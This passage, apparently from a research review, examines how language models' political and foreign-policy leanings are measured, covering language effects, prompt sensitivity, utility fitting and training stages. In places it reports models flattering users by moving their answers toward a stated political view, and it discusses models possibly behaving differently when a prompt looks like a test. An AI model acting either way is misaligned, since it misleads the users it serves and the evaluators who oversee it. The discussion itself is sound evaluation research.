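The same study gives reason to be cautious about rankings made in English, which much of the evidence about foreign policy relies on. When the researchers asked in Spanish or French instead of English, four or five of the ten possible pairs among the five models changed order, depending on the axis. Some of the models had nearly equal scores, so not every reversal is meaningful.

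Translation is a much bigger problem for rare languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) scored models on translating texts through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on sequences of widely used languages and 89.9 on moderately used ones, but 75.4 on rare African and South American ones. The next-best model scored only 43.7 on the rare ones. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) checked its translations by translating them back into English. The Zulu translations matched the original wording noticeably less well than those in the other languages, even though Zulu has many millions of speakers and much more written text than Sango.

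### Weak command of a language

Even a perfect translation is of little use if the model can't understand it. Chupilkin didn't measure how well the models knew each language, and no published study has tested this explanation on his data, so it remains an inference from how the balance works.

Suppose the model rates the pro-Russian statements 20 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 70 in a language it handles well, for a balance of −50. In a rare language, it cannot interpret 40% of the statements on each side and rates all of those 50. The balance is now 0.6 × −50 = −30. This looks like a shift of 20 points towards Russia, although the model's ratings of the other statements are unchanged. The balance would still be −30 if the model gave the statements it cannot interpret a rating other than 50, as long as that rating was the same for both sides.

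Models understand some languages much less well than others. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested how well five models understood evidence in different languages and found that the gap from English generally widened as the amount of text available in a language fell. Claude Sonnet 5, one of Chupilkin's three models, had the highest English score (0.489) but also the largest average gap (0.101).

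The most Russia-leaning countries on Chupilkin's list fit this explanation. The Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives, Algeria and Laos each have an official language with relatively little text online. Chupilkin points out that the Central African Republic, Mali and Algeria have military ties with Russia. But the Central African Republic's score of −38.3 appears to be the average of the scores for its two official languages, French and Sango. If Sango scores −27.3, French must score about −49.2, which is slightly more pro-Ukrainian than the average country. Sango alone therefore puts the country at the top of the list, and there is so little text in Sango that poor comprehension seems a more likely cause than Russian influence on that text.

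A model's weak command of a language can't explain everything, because it only pulls the balance towards zero and so can't make answers in Ukrainian more one-sided than answers in English. Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian also have much less text than English, yet the countries where people speak them are among the most pro-Ukrainian on the list. Mandarin has an enormous amount of text, yet its balance is closer to zero than Russian's. The correlation with aid is also hard to attribute to rare languages, since most of the 41 donors are wealthy countries with well-documented languages.

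Similarly, in the US–China study, the averages that Guey and colleagues report imply a score of about +0.1 in English and −0.7 in Mandarin across the 11 models. Poor comprehension would not move the answers past zero to the opposite side. So some languages probably carry different political content, and this probably explains much of the variation among Chupilkin's European languages. His results for languages such as Sango don't yet support any political interpretation.

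Studies of domestic politics show no simple relationship between how much text a language has and how far it shifts a model's position. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved models' positions about as much as French and German did. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found average scores on opposite sides of neutral for English (−1.10) and Northern Sotho (+1.22), and scores close to zero for French and Spanish. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) found less consistent answers in languages with less text, but warned that these languages also differ in script, region and translation quality.

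Hedging in a language could have the same effect as a weak command of it. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the shares of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers vary with the language of the prompt. A general tendency to agree would raise both of Chupilkin's averages equally and leave the balance between them unchanged, but a tendency to answer near the middle of the scale would shrink it.

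Adding two kinds of statements would help distinguish weak command of Sango from a real shift towards Russia. The first is paired statements with obvious answers, such as that Paris or Lyon is the capital of France. If the gap between true and false statements shrank in Sango as much as the balance did, weak command would be enough to explain the change. The second is statements about the war on which the models favour Russia's side in English. Weak command would make the answers to these less pro-Russian in Sango, whereas a real shift would make them more so.

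### A wargame in English and Turkish

*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) had six models act in a simulated crisis instead of rating statements. They played out a dispute over an invented sea, based on the Greek-Turkish dispute in the Eastern Mediterranean, in ten five-round games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o then scored 586 public statements for coercive rhetoric, from 0 (cooperative) to 1 (highly coercive).

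| Model | Role modelled on | English | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Greece | 0.645 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o | Turkey | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Mistral Large | France and the EU | 0.834 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 0.480 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Russia | 0.445 | 0.385 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | International institution | 0.870 | 0.755 |

Llama's statements became more threatening in Turkish, while Gemini's became much milder. Mehmetcik concludes that language affects some models strongly and in opposite directions. He counts the results for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek as statistically significant after the Holm correction, which guards against chance findings when a study runs many tests. With 12 tests, the three smallest p-values must be below about 0.0042, 0.0045 and 0.005 (0.05 divided by 12, 11 and 10). The published values are 0.002, 0.005 and 0.006, so only Llama's clearly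 passes.

The design can't show that the model caused even that result, because each model played only one role. Any model playing Greece might have changed in the same way. Mehmetcik acknowledges this and notes that Turkish texts probably portray Greece as an adversary. A model playing Greece in Turkish could be imitating that portrayal. He argues that such associations can't explain the whole pattern, since the model playing Turkey barely changed. But that model was GPT-4o, which might have reacted differently in another role.

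The six models also played against each other and all switched language at once, so Gemini may have softened because its opponents changed their tone. The Turkish briefing calls one side's maritime doctrine *Mavi Kıta*, which closely resembles *Mavi Vatan*, the name of Turkey's real doctrine. The English name, "Azure Continental doctrine", is less recognisable, so the models may have associated the Turkish games more strongly with the real dispute.

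Nobody checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings for these games. Mehmetcik rightly points out that a judge that rated all Turkish text as more aggressive couldn't produce both increases and decreases, but GPT-4o could still misjudge particular styles of Turkish. In an earlier run, GPT-5.5 had shown a large increase in coercion. Mehmetcik attributes GPT-4o's much smaller change to improvements OpenAI made between the two models, but GPT-4o is the older one.

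A stronger version would rotate each model through all six roles against the same scripted opponents in both languages, and add a second Turkish briefing without the familiar name. If Llama still made more threats in Turkish, the language would be the most likely cause.

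## Telling a lasting orientation from an effect of the prompt

The models that rated statements about the war in Ukraine took the same side in every language, but by very different margins. Most measurements in this field have the same difficulty, because researchers see a model's leaning only through a particular prompt. They can ask the same thing in several ways and measure how much of the score stays the same. Studies that do this mostly find that rewording the prompt doesn't change the broad direction of a political lean, but does change its size and many individual answers. Few of these studies have tested foreign policy.

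### Splitting a score into parts

Suppose researchers give several models the same set of crises, word the prompt in several ways, and record how often each model recommends force. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + noise

The model effect is the difference between one model's average score and the average of all the models. The prompt effect is how much one wording raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction is any further change a wording causes in one model but not the others. Noise is the difference between repeated answers to the same prompt.

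The table gives invented percentages for three models, leaving out noise.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 55 | 25 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30 |

Neither A nor B has a stable position. A, for example, looks fairly hawkish on prompt 1 and dovish on prompt 2. But A scores ten points above B on every prompt, so their ranking is stable. The overall mean of the two is 35, the model effects are +5 for A and −5 for B, and the prompt effects are +20, −20, +15 and −15. Adding the mean, the model effect and the prompt effect gives every score exactly (A on prompt 1 is 35 + 5 + 20 = 60), so there is no interaction between model and prompt.

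If model C, which has the same average as B, takes B's place, A scores 40 points higher than C on prompt 1, 30 lower on prompt 2, 40 higher on prompt 3 and 10 lower on prompt 4. Which model looks more hawkish therefore depends on the prompt. The prompt effects shrink to +5, 0, 0 and −5, and most of the variation now comes from the interaction between model and prompt. A's score of 60 on prompt 1 is the overall average of 35, plus 5 for the model, 5 for the prompt and 15 for the interaction.

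Let M, P, I and E be the variances of the model effects, the prompt effects, the interactions and the noise. The share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models is

share = M / (M + P + I + E)

For a ranking, P drops out, because a change that moves every model equally can't alter their order. If researchers average over n prompts and ask each one r times, the share becomes

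share for a ranking = M / (M + I/n + E/(n × r))

For A and B, the standard estimates are M = 50, P = 417 and I = 0. Lasting differences therefore account for only 11% of the variation in single scores but for all of the ranking. For A and C, A's average lead of 10 points has a standard error of about 18 and the estimate of M is zero, so C could easily come out ahead on four new prompts.

In the second formula, repeating the same prompt reduces only the noise, while adding different prompts also reduces the effect of the interaction. If the interaction varies as much as the models do and there is no noise, one prompt gives a share of 50%, four give 80% and nine give 90%. Many foreign policy studies repeat one prompt, or use it once on thousands of items, so they can't tell A and B from A and C.

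The formula only makes sense if the prompts differ in ways that shouldn't matter. GPT-5.2 was far more restrained in Payne's nuclear crises without a deadline than with one, but a deadline changes the situation, and a sensible adviser might respond to it. A large M can also come from a lasting habit unrelated to foreign policy. GPT-5 supported 97% of UN resolutions. If it did so because it endorses most agreeable texts, it would probably support them under many wordings, and the formula would count that habit as a lasting difference between models.

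### Forced answers, essays and crisis advice

An influential demonstration of prompt effects concerns domestic politics. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the Political Compass, a test of 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only seven of the propositions concern the respondent's country and the world.

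When the prompt listed the four answers without requiring the model to choose one, even the most compliant model gave a usable answer only 76% of the time, and four models never did. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, the models stressed in 95 that they couldn't express an opinion and gave arguments for both sides in 63. Most earlier studies had added an instruction to choose. Röttger and colleagues object that an answer a model gives only when forced to take a side is weak evidence of a leaning.

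The wording of the question mattered too. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition moved its score from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes, each of which runs from −10 to +10. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Still, both models in this part of the study, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings.

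Röttger and colleagues then asked the same two models to argue for a clear position in an open format, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23, while neither model moved the other way on any proposition. This one-sided change looks more like a difference in how readily the models agree in each format than a change in political outlook, which would normally raise agreement with some propositions and lower it with others.

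A study of crisis advice from the same year shows why the type of instability matters. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) used the Taiwan Strait game that Lamparth had earlier given to human experts. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise the US president in their own words, and collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each simulation. They automatically scored how much each pair of answers differed, with 0 meaning identical and 1 meaning roughly unrelated. On test texts, the average score was 0.08 when synonyms were swapped in and 0.37 when the meaning changed, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a difference in substance. All five models scored above that level.

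One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 for inconsistency. The first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now. The second recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese boats. Both also recommended talks with China and an appeal to the United Nations. The measure counts any difference in content, so a model could score high by proposing different moderate steps each time. A high score therefore doesn't show that the advice swung between hawkish and dovish.

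Shrivastava and colleagues also turned off randomness in four OpenAI models and reworded the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers to these prompts differed significantly less than repeated answers to one prompt at the models' default randomness setting, although the abstract suggests that rewording can matter more than randomness. They differed about as much as repeated answers with randomness set to a fifth of the default (less, in GPT-4's case). For this crisis, then, a single answer was a poor guide to what the same model would write if given the same prompt again. The models are now old, and the size of the problem may have changed.

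### Newer tests of survey answers

Models' answers may be more sensitive to the prompt on questions about beliefs than on questions of fact. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested this with Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three sets of factual questions and three sets about politics and values. For each question and type of change to the prompt, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer, so a share of 1 means the answer never changed.

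| What changed | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels, such as numbers instead of letters | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average of all seven types of change | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The figures for option order are surprisingly low. A model that can answer a factual question should usually pick the correct option wherever it appears in the list, which would keep the share well above one-half. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer when they reordered the options, but belief questions have no correct answer, and they don't clearly explain how they matched the reordered options for those questions. If the scoring compared letters instead of the opinions next to them, a model that always chose the same opinion would appear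 inconsistent. Without option order, the averages are 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for belief questions, so the gap is smaller but remains.

The answer scales may explain part of the rest. A move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change, just like a move from "agree" to "disagree", although the first barely alters the political position. Factual questions have no such neighbouring answers.

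The way an answer is generated can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models' answers to 143 World Values Survey questions with people's answers, using the average squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Between human populations, this difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

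Libovický had a Mistral model reason before answering and sampled many answers. Its difference from Americans was 0.022, about as small as the difference between two Western countries. When he instead took the most probable continuation at each step, the difference rose to 0.188, well above the difference between any two countries in the comparison. Someone who read only one result could conclude that the model shared American values or that it held very different ones, depending on which result they read.

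Libovický also checked whether a model's answers to different questions correlate the way people's do. For instance, people who want a bigger role for religion may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. He calculated these correlations for each population and each model and measured how far apart the patterns were. The human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. The Mistral setup that closely matched Americans' average answers differed from Americans by 1.62, so it did not reproduce the combinations of views that real Americans hold. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were.

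The most thorough of these tests, *Navigating the digital spectrum*, placed eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on the Political Compass under 300 combinations of language, wording, layout and option order. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the larger models were still left-libertarian on average. The largest Gemma model's most probable answer to an economic proposition was left-leaning 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that ignored the content.

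The smallest Gemma model scored 50%, and its answers contained no detectable political signal. An ordinary test would still have classified it as moderate, because it was close to the centre of the compass.

The study also calculated that a model that always chose the first option would score +4.36 on the social axis, which is strongly authoritarian, because the first option is normally "strongly disagree". Reversing the order of the options in half of the prompts cancels this effect. It doesn't cancel a tendency to agree, since a model can choose "agree" wherever it appears in the list.

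When Qwen models used their reasoning mode, their positions scattered over an area about half as large, but their average position also moved 0.33 points to the left. Less scatter therefore doesn't guarantee a better measurement of the same orientation. The runs with and without reasoning used different settings, so the reasoning itself may not have caused these changes. In foreign policy tests, adding a third option or asking for a justification also changed some models' apparent leanings.

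### Positions that survive rewording

Models' votes on parliamentary motions provide the clearest evidence of stability. Chen and colleagues had models vote on thousands of motions and varied the instructions for the Dutch and Norwegian ones. They added detail, asked for "support" or "oppose" instead of "for" or "against", or reversed the order of the two answers. Small models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely did. The models' overall positions and their agreement with each party barely changed.

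A position based on 2,701 Dutch motions or 10,584 Norwegian ones can stay the same even if many votes change, as long as the changes don't all favour one side. That is an advantage over a questionnaire with 62 propositions, of which only 18 affect the economic score. However, Chen and colleagues reworded only the instructions, not the motions. A model that votes for motions because they sound constructive will do so however the instructions are worded.

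Attributing a motion to a right-wing party, a politically meaningful change, did affect the votes. Most models became less likely to support the motion, even though its text was identical. Naming Russia as the supporter of a customs platform had a similar effect. A model's answers can therefore stay stable when the wording changes but still shift strongly depending on who is named as a supporter.

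Another check is to give models realistic writing tasks, since people ask chatbots to draft text more often than to complete questionnaires. The benchmark *IssueBench* (Röttger and colleagues, 2026) does this on a large scale. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that *IssueBench* found persistent biases across models, and that these biases depended on the issue. This suggests that political leanings are not just a product of forced-choice questions. It also makes a single left–right score less informative, since a model could lean one way on migration and another on trade.

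Neither the parliamentary votes nor *IssueBench* isolates foreign policy, and the studies of survey answers barely cover it. Among the tests of rewording described so far, only the Taiwan Strait game was about foreign policy throughout, and it measured how much the advice varied rather than which way it leaned. The evidence that broad positions survive rewording therefore comes almost entirely from domestic politics. Broad positions on foreign policy probably survive it too, but models have fewer familiar party positions to draw on in a crisis, so their answers might be less stable.

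### Do coherent choices reveal values?

Some researchers check whether a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other, instead of comparing its answers to different wordings of the same question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

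They then looked for a set of utilities, numbers that say how much a model values each outcome, that would explain the choices. In their version, the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

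Such numbers fit well only if the model's choices are coherent. If a model prefers the treaty to a threat, a threat to seizure, and seizure to the treaty, its preferences form a cycle, which no set of utilities can explain. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The share of cycles fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

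The result most relevant to foreign policy concerns how a model values lives in different countries. Arctotherium recounts in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* that GPT-4o valued Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones. After Nigerians, it ranked Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese and Japanese, in that order, followed by several European nationalities.

Nobody asked GPT-4o to name a ratio. The researchers had it choose between outcomes in which various numbers of people from various countries are saved from a terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number saved:

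utility = a + b × ln(number saved)

If b is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e^(d/b), where d is the difference in a. A difference of 3b gives a rate of 20 to 1, while 0.5b gives 1.6 to 1. Modest changes in the fitted utilities can therefore produce large changes in the exchange rate.

One objection is that the prompt omits the deaths of the people in the other option. A model could therefore take the question as a choice between two pieces of news, and a rescue in a country with poor hospitals might be better news because it is less expected. In a public rerun that spelled out both the rescue and the deaths in each option, GPT-4o still ranked Nigerians above Japanese and Japanese above Americans, but the number of American lives it treated as equal to one Japanese life fell from about 6 to 1.7.

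Mazeika replied that the original wording deliberately compared two states of the world, and that an explicit trade-off describes different states. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it makes the phrase "the value of a life" misleading. Mazeika also reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering, and accepted that a model has no single set of utilities for every context.

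A second dispute is about whether choosing by position shows indifference. Some models pick option A in both orders, so the outcome they choose changes with the order. Mazeika interprets this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, just as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. This reading seems reasonable if the model picks A every time, because averaging the two orders then gives each outcome 50%. But suppose a model picks A in every run when A is the treaty and in 90% of runs when A is seizure. It then chooses the treaty in 100% of runs in one order and 10% in the other, an average of 55%. The fitted utilities would show a slight preference for the treaty, even though the order of the options would almost completely determine the model's choice in any actual conversation.

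Coherence is also limited evidence of values, because a program that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never make circular choices either. Coherence under one template also doesn't show that the preferences last. Model C in the earlier example could make coherent choices under prompt 1 and different but equally coherent ones under prompt 2. Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that large models don't choose between such outcomes at random, but this doesn't show whether GPT-4o would favour Nigerians when advising a government on how to divide medical aid. Researchers could test that by asking it for such advice.

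### Agreement with the user

A model may also adjust its answer to the person asking. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured this in ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They covered ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, including the wars between Israel and the Palestinians and between Russia and Ukraine. They put a short description of the user before questions from national election surveys and scored each answer on a five-point scale.

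Every model that gave enough usable replies answered self-described liberals and self-described conservatives differently, always moving towards the user's side. The gap between the two groups was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Since the models adapted mainly to a stated political view, flattery is a more likely explanation than stereotypes about what different groups believe.

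The wording of a question had a similar effect even when users gave no information about themselves. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Across all the models, the terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points, and by 1.10 on Gaza, the topic with the largest effect. The seven models with public weights changed sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models differed widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

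Loaded terms can carry claims, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge, so a model's response to them is not purely a prompt effect. Someone who calls the seizure of the valley a "liberation" is making a claim about who has a right to it. A model that accepts the claim without comment may be flattering the user, or may simply be answering the question as asked.

A government adviser who consults a model risks getting back their own view with better arguments. If Norvia's hawks and doves consult the same model, each side could find support for its position, and the model's average leaning would describe neither conversation. The published results for user ideology combine all ten topics, so they don't show how strong this effect is on the two wars. "Liberal" and "conservative" are also crude labels for views on foreign policy, so a better test would introduce the user as a hawk or a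 dove.

Assigning the model a political character can also have large effects. Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven models with public weights 200,000 short character descriptions and then the Political Compass test. Adding a right-authoritarian label to the descriptions moved all seven models in that direction.

### Knowing that it is a test

If a model answers differently when its prompt looks like a test, rewording the test questions will not reveal the difference. The shift would be the same under every wording, so the calculation would assign it to the overall mean or to the model effect.

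There is little direct evidence on how this affects political measurements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* compared prompts with and without the Political Compass's official disclaimer, which reminded the model that it was taking a political test. With the disclaimer, most runs moved slightly towards the centre, but some moved away from it. The study attributes the shift to how the prompt framed the task and does not take it as evidence that the model became more neutral.

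That comparison also can't show how a model behaves when it believes the situation is real, because a list of propositions with four lettered answers looks like a test with or without a disclaimer. Most foreign policy tests are also easy to recognise as tests. A prompt that describes country A and country B and asks for a single letter hardly resembles a request from a foreign ministry. Researchers could put the same dispute inside an ordinary task, such as editing a draft briefing with attached notes, and compare the model's advice with its answers to the lettered version. If the advice and the answers differed, researchers would still have to find out whether the model had recognised the test or had responded to a different kind of task.

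### A design that could separate the sources

A useful test of a model's foreign policy orientation could start with 60 short descriptions of crises, each written in five ways that keep the facts the same. Every model should be given every version. If each model got its own wording, it would be impossible to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model.

Each crisis also needs a mirrored question. The first version asks whether Norvia should seize the valley, and the second asks whether it should leave the valley to Telmar. Suppose a model says yes to the first 60% of the time and to the second 70% of the time. It favours seizure in 60% of its answers to the first version and 30% of its answers to the second, an average of 45%. It says yes in 65% of all answers, which suggests that it tends to agree. A test with only the first question would have made the model appear to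 lean towards force.

With both orders of the options and three repeats, this comes to 60 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 3,600 answers per model, about 5% of the number of questions in CFPD. The repeats measure noise, and the five wordings measure the prompt effect and the interaction. Researchers should also score simple programs the same way, including one that always agrees, one that always picks the first option and one that answers at random. If a model's score matches one of theirs, a view on foreign policy isn't needed to explain it.

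Researchers should also present the same crises as open tasks, asking for a one-page memo without listing options. The user could express hawkish views in some requests, dovish views in others and no opinion in the rest. People who don't know which model wrote a memo, or for whom, could then judge what it recommends. If a model leaned towards restraint in the lettered questions and in the memos for all three kinds of user, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting orientation than exists for any model tested so far.

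Finally, foreign policy specialists should answer a sample of the questions, with the same changes in wording and order. Wording affects people's answers too, and it would be unfair to expect a model to be more consistent than experts are.

Models A and C show how much variation reversing the order of the options could add by itself. Suppose prompts 1 and 2 were the same text with the options in opposite orders, and so were prompts 3 and 4. Averaging each pair gives A scores of 40 and 40, and C scores of 35 and 25. A is then more hawkish than C under both wordings, and most of the apparent inconsistency in the table comes from the two models favoring options in opposite positions.

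## Which stage of training produces the leaning

A model that advised restraint however an adviser worded the request would have a lasting leaning, but its answers would not show where that leaning came from. It could come from the text the model learned to predict, from post-training, or from instructions that the developer adds whenever someone uses the model. The source affects how hard the leaning is to change, because a government can rewrite instructions in a minute but can't easily replace trillions of words of training text.

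In May 2026, Bladon and Bent concluded that leanings towards particular countries come from post-training. The same month, a paper in *Nature* found that state media in the training text can produce them. The two results are compatible, and neither shows that a single stage produces all such leanings.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent compared the base and post-trained versions of seven small models with public weights. Four come from Chinese developers (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and Zhipu's GLM 4), two from American ones (Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4) and one from the French company Mistral. Both versions of a model share their pretraining, so a difference between them should come from post-training.

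The test has 79 short stories about two countries, whose names come from 28 pairs. In one story, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down, killing the crew. One side says the aircraft entered because of a navigation error, and the other says it did so deliberately. The model must say which country acted more justifiably, A or B. Some stories name the aggressor first, and others name the defender first.

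The researchers calculate the log-odds from the probabilities the model gives to the letters A and B, and ask every question with the countries in both orders. Suppose the log-odds favour Norvia by 1.5 when Norvia is option A and by 0.5 when it is option B. The average, +1.0, is the preference for Norvia, and the 0.5 difference from the average in each order is a bias towards option A. The researchers also ask which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours Norvia should score about −1.0 on this question. If it scores +1.0 again, it is probably picking Norvia's name whatever the question. The main results use only the 31 stories for which the score changed sign between the two questions in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language.

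The table shows how far each model favoured China in English, averaged over China's seven opponents. The figures for the Western models combine numbers from different parts of the paper.

| Model | Developer's country | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
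| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |
| Llama 3 and Gemma 4 | United States | −0.2 to −0.3 | about −1.0 | −0.7 to −0.8 |

Qwen's odds in China's favour rose from nearly even in its base version to about 18 to 1 in its post-trained version. The preference was strongest against Japan and the United States (over +4.3 for both) and weakest against Indonesia (+0.78). It was as large on routine subjects such as trade and airspace as on sensitive ones such as sovereignty and nuclear programmes. Among eight invented countries, Qwen also favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, while Mistral favoured "Bretherland" most.

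The post-trained models also received a sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives. For Qwen and Mistral, the researchers checked that this sentence did not cause the gap between the versions. Giving it to both versions or to neither changed the gap by at most about 0.3.

### Six out of seven

Bladon and Bent count a model as moving in its developer's direction if a Chinese model moved towards China or a Western model moved away from it. Six of the seven models did, all except Yi. If every model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of each change gives p = 0.032, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

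That second result depends on GLM, whose base version, unlike the others, already treated countries very differently. Post-training reduced those differences in GLM but increased them in every other family. The researchers suspect that the published "base" model had already been trained on some instruction data. They exclude GLM from their claim that base models are nearly neutral but still count its change in both tests. Without GLM, the changes in the table give p-values of about 0.22 and 0.07.

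A model that moves away from China does not necessarily move towards its developer's country. The Western models disfavoured China least when its opponent was the United States, which is hard to explain if American developers had made their models pro-American. The post-trained model from Mistral, a French company, scored France at −1.46 in English. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Qwen is good evidence that post-training can give a model a strong leaning, but it is much less certain that post-training usually favours the developer's country.

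Even Qwen's leaning was hard to see in its written answers. When the models had to explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, Qwen's score fell to +0.84, and it chose China about as often as China's opponent. It tended to pick option B and defend it. When China was option B, it wrote that China's action was more justified, and when Indonesia was option B in the mirror-image story, it wrote the same about Indonesia. GLM's score moved away from zero, from −0.10 to −2.47, so GLM looks neutral when it answers directly and anti-China when it reasons first.

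### Why a base model is hard to question

The claim that bias begins in post-training requires the base models to be neutral, but Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a leaning this format can't reveal. Qwen's base version put 99.8% of its probability on the two letters, so it followed the format, but a model can produce a letter without connecting it to the country beside it. The filter doesn't rule this out, because it pools the base and post-trained models. If every post-trained model reversed its answer correctly and the base models did so half the time by chance, the average story would still pass with 75%. Mistral's base version put only 0.04% of its probability on the letters, so its score means very little.

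Surveys have the same problem. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked more than thirty models questions from the European Values Study, each in 5,760 versions that differed in language, option order, labels and the last character of the prompt. They kept only the seven models that gave their most common answer at least 40% of the time, twice what random guessing among five options would produce. All seven were post-trained.

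Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, cite this result as evidence that surveys don't work on base models. They used perplexity instead, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

P is the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and L is the text's length in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The measure works on base models because they learned to predict text.

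Lerner and Yvon applied it to party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages, using five pairs of base and post-trained models. Nationalist and radical-right parties were usually the hardest to predict, and social democrats the easiest. Post-training hardly changed the order. In the European Parliament, for example, Qwen3-8B's base version had a perplexity of 14.2 for the social democrats and 17.2 for members outside any group. After post-training, the figures were 21.7 and 26.8. Across the eight groups, the scores before and after post-training correlated at 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models. Lerner and Yvon conclude that this kind of political unfairness comes from pretraining.

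The perplexity result doesn't refute the claim about post-training, even though it looks like the opposite of what Bladon and Bent found. A model can predict a speech well without favoring its position. A party's speeches may be easy to predict because the training data contained many similar ones, or because they are full of stock phrases. Post-training can change which side a model takes without changing how well it predicts each side's language. The result does show that base models predict some political texts better than others, a difference that a survey would miss.

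A similar method could test the base models on disputes between countries. A researcher could present the airspace story as a news report and compare the probabilities of two closing sentences, one saying that Norvia's action was justified and the other that Telmar's was. If Qwen's base version were neutral on these disputes too, the case that post-training produces the leaning would be much stronger.

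Base models may also have leanings of other kinds, as GPT-4-Base's violent play in the crisis games suggests.

### State media in the training text

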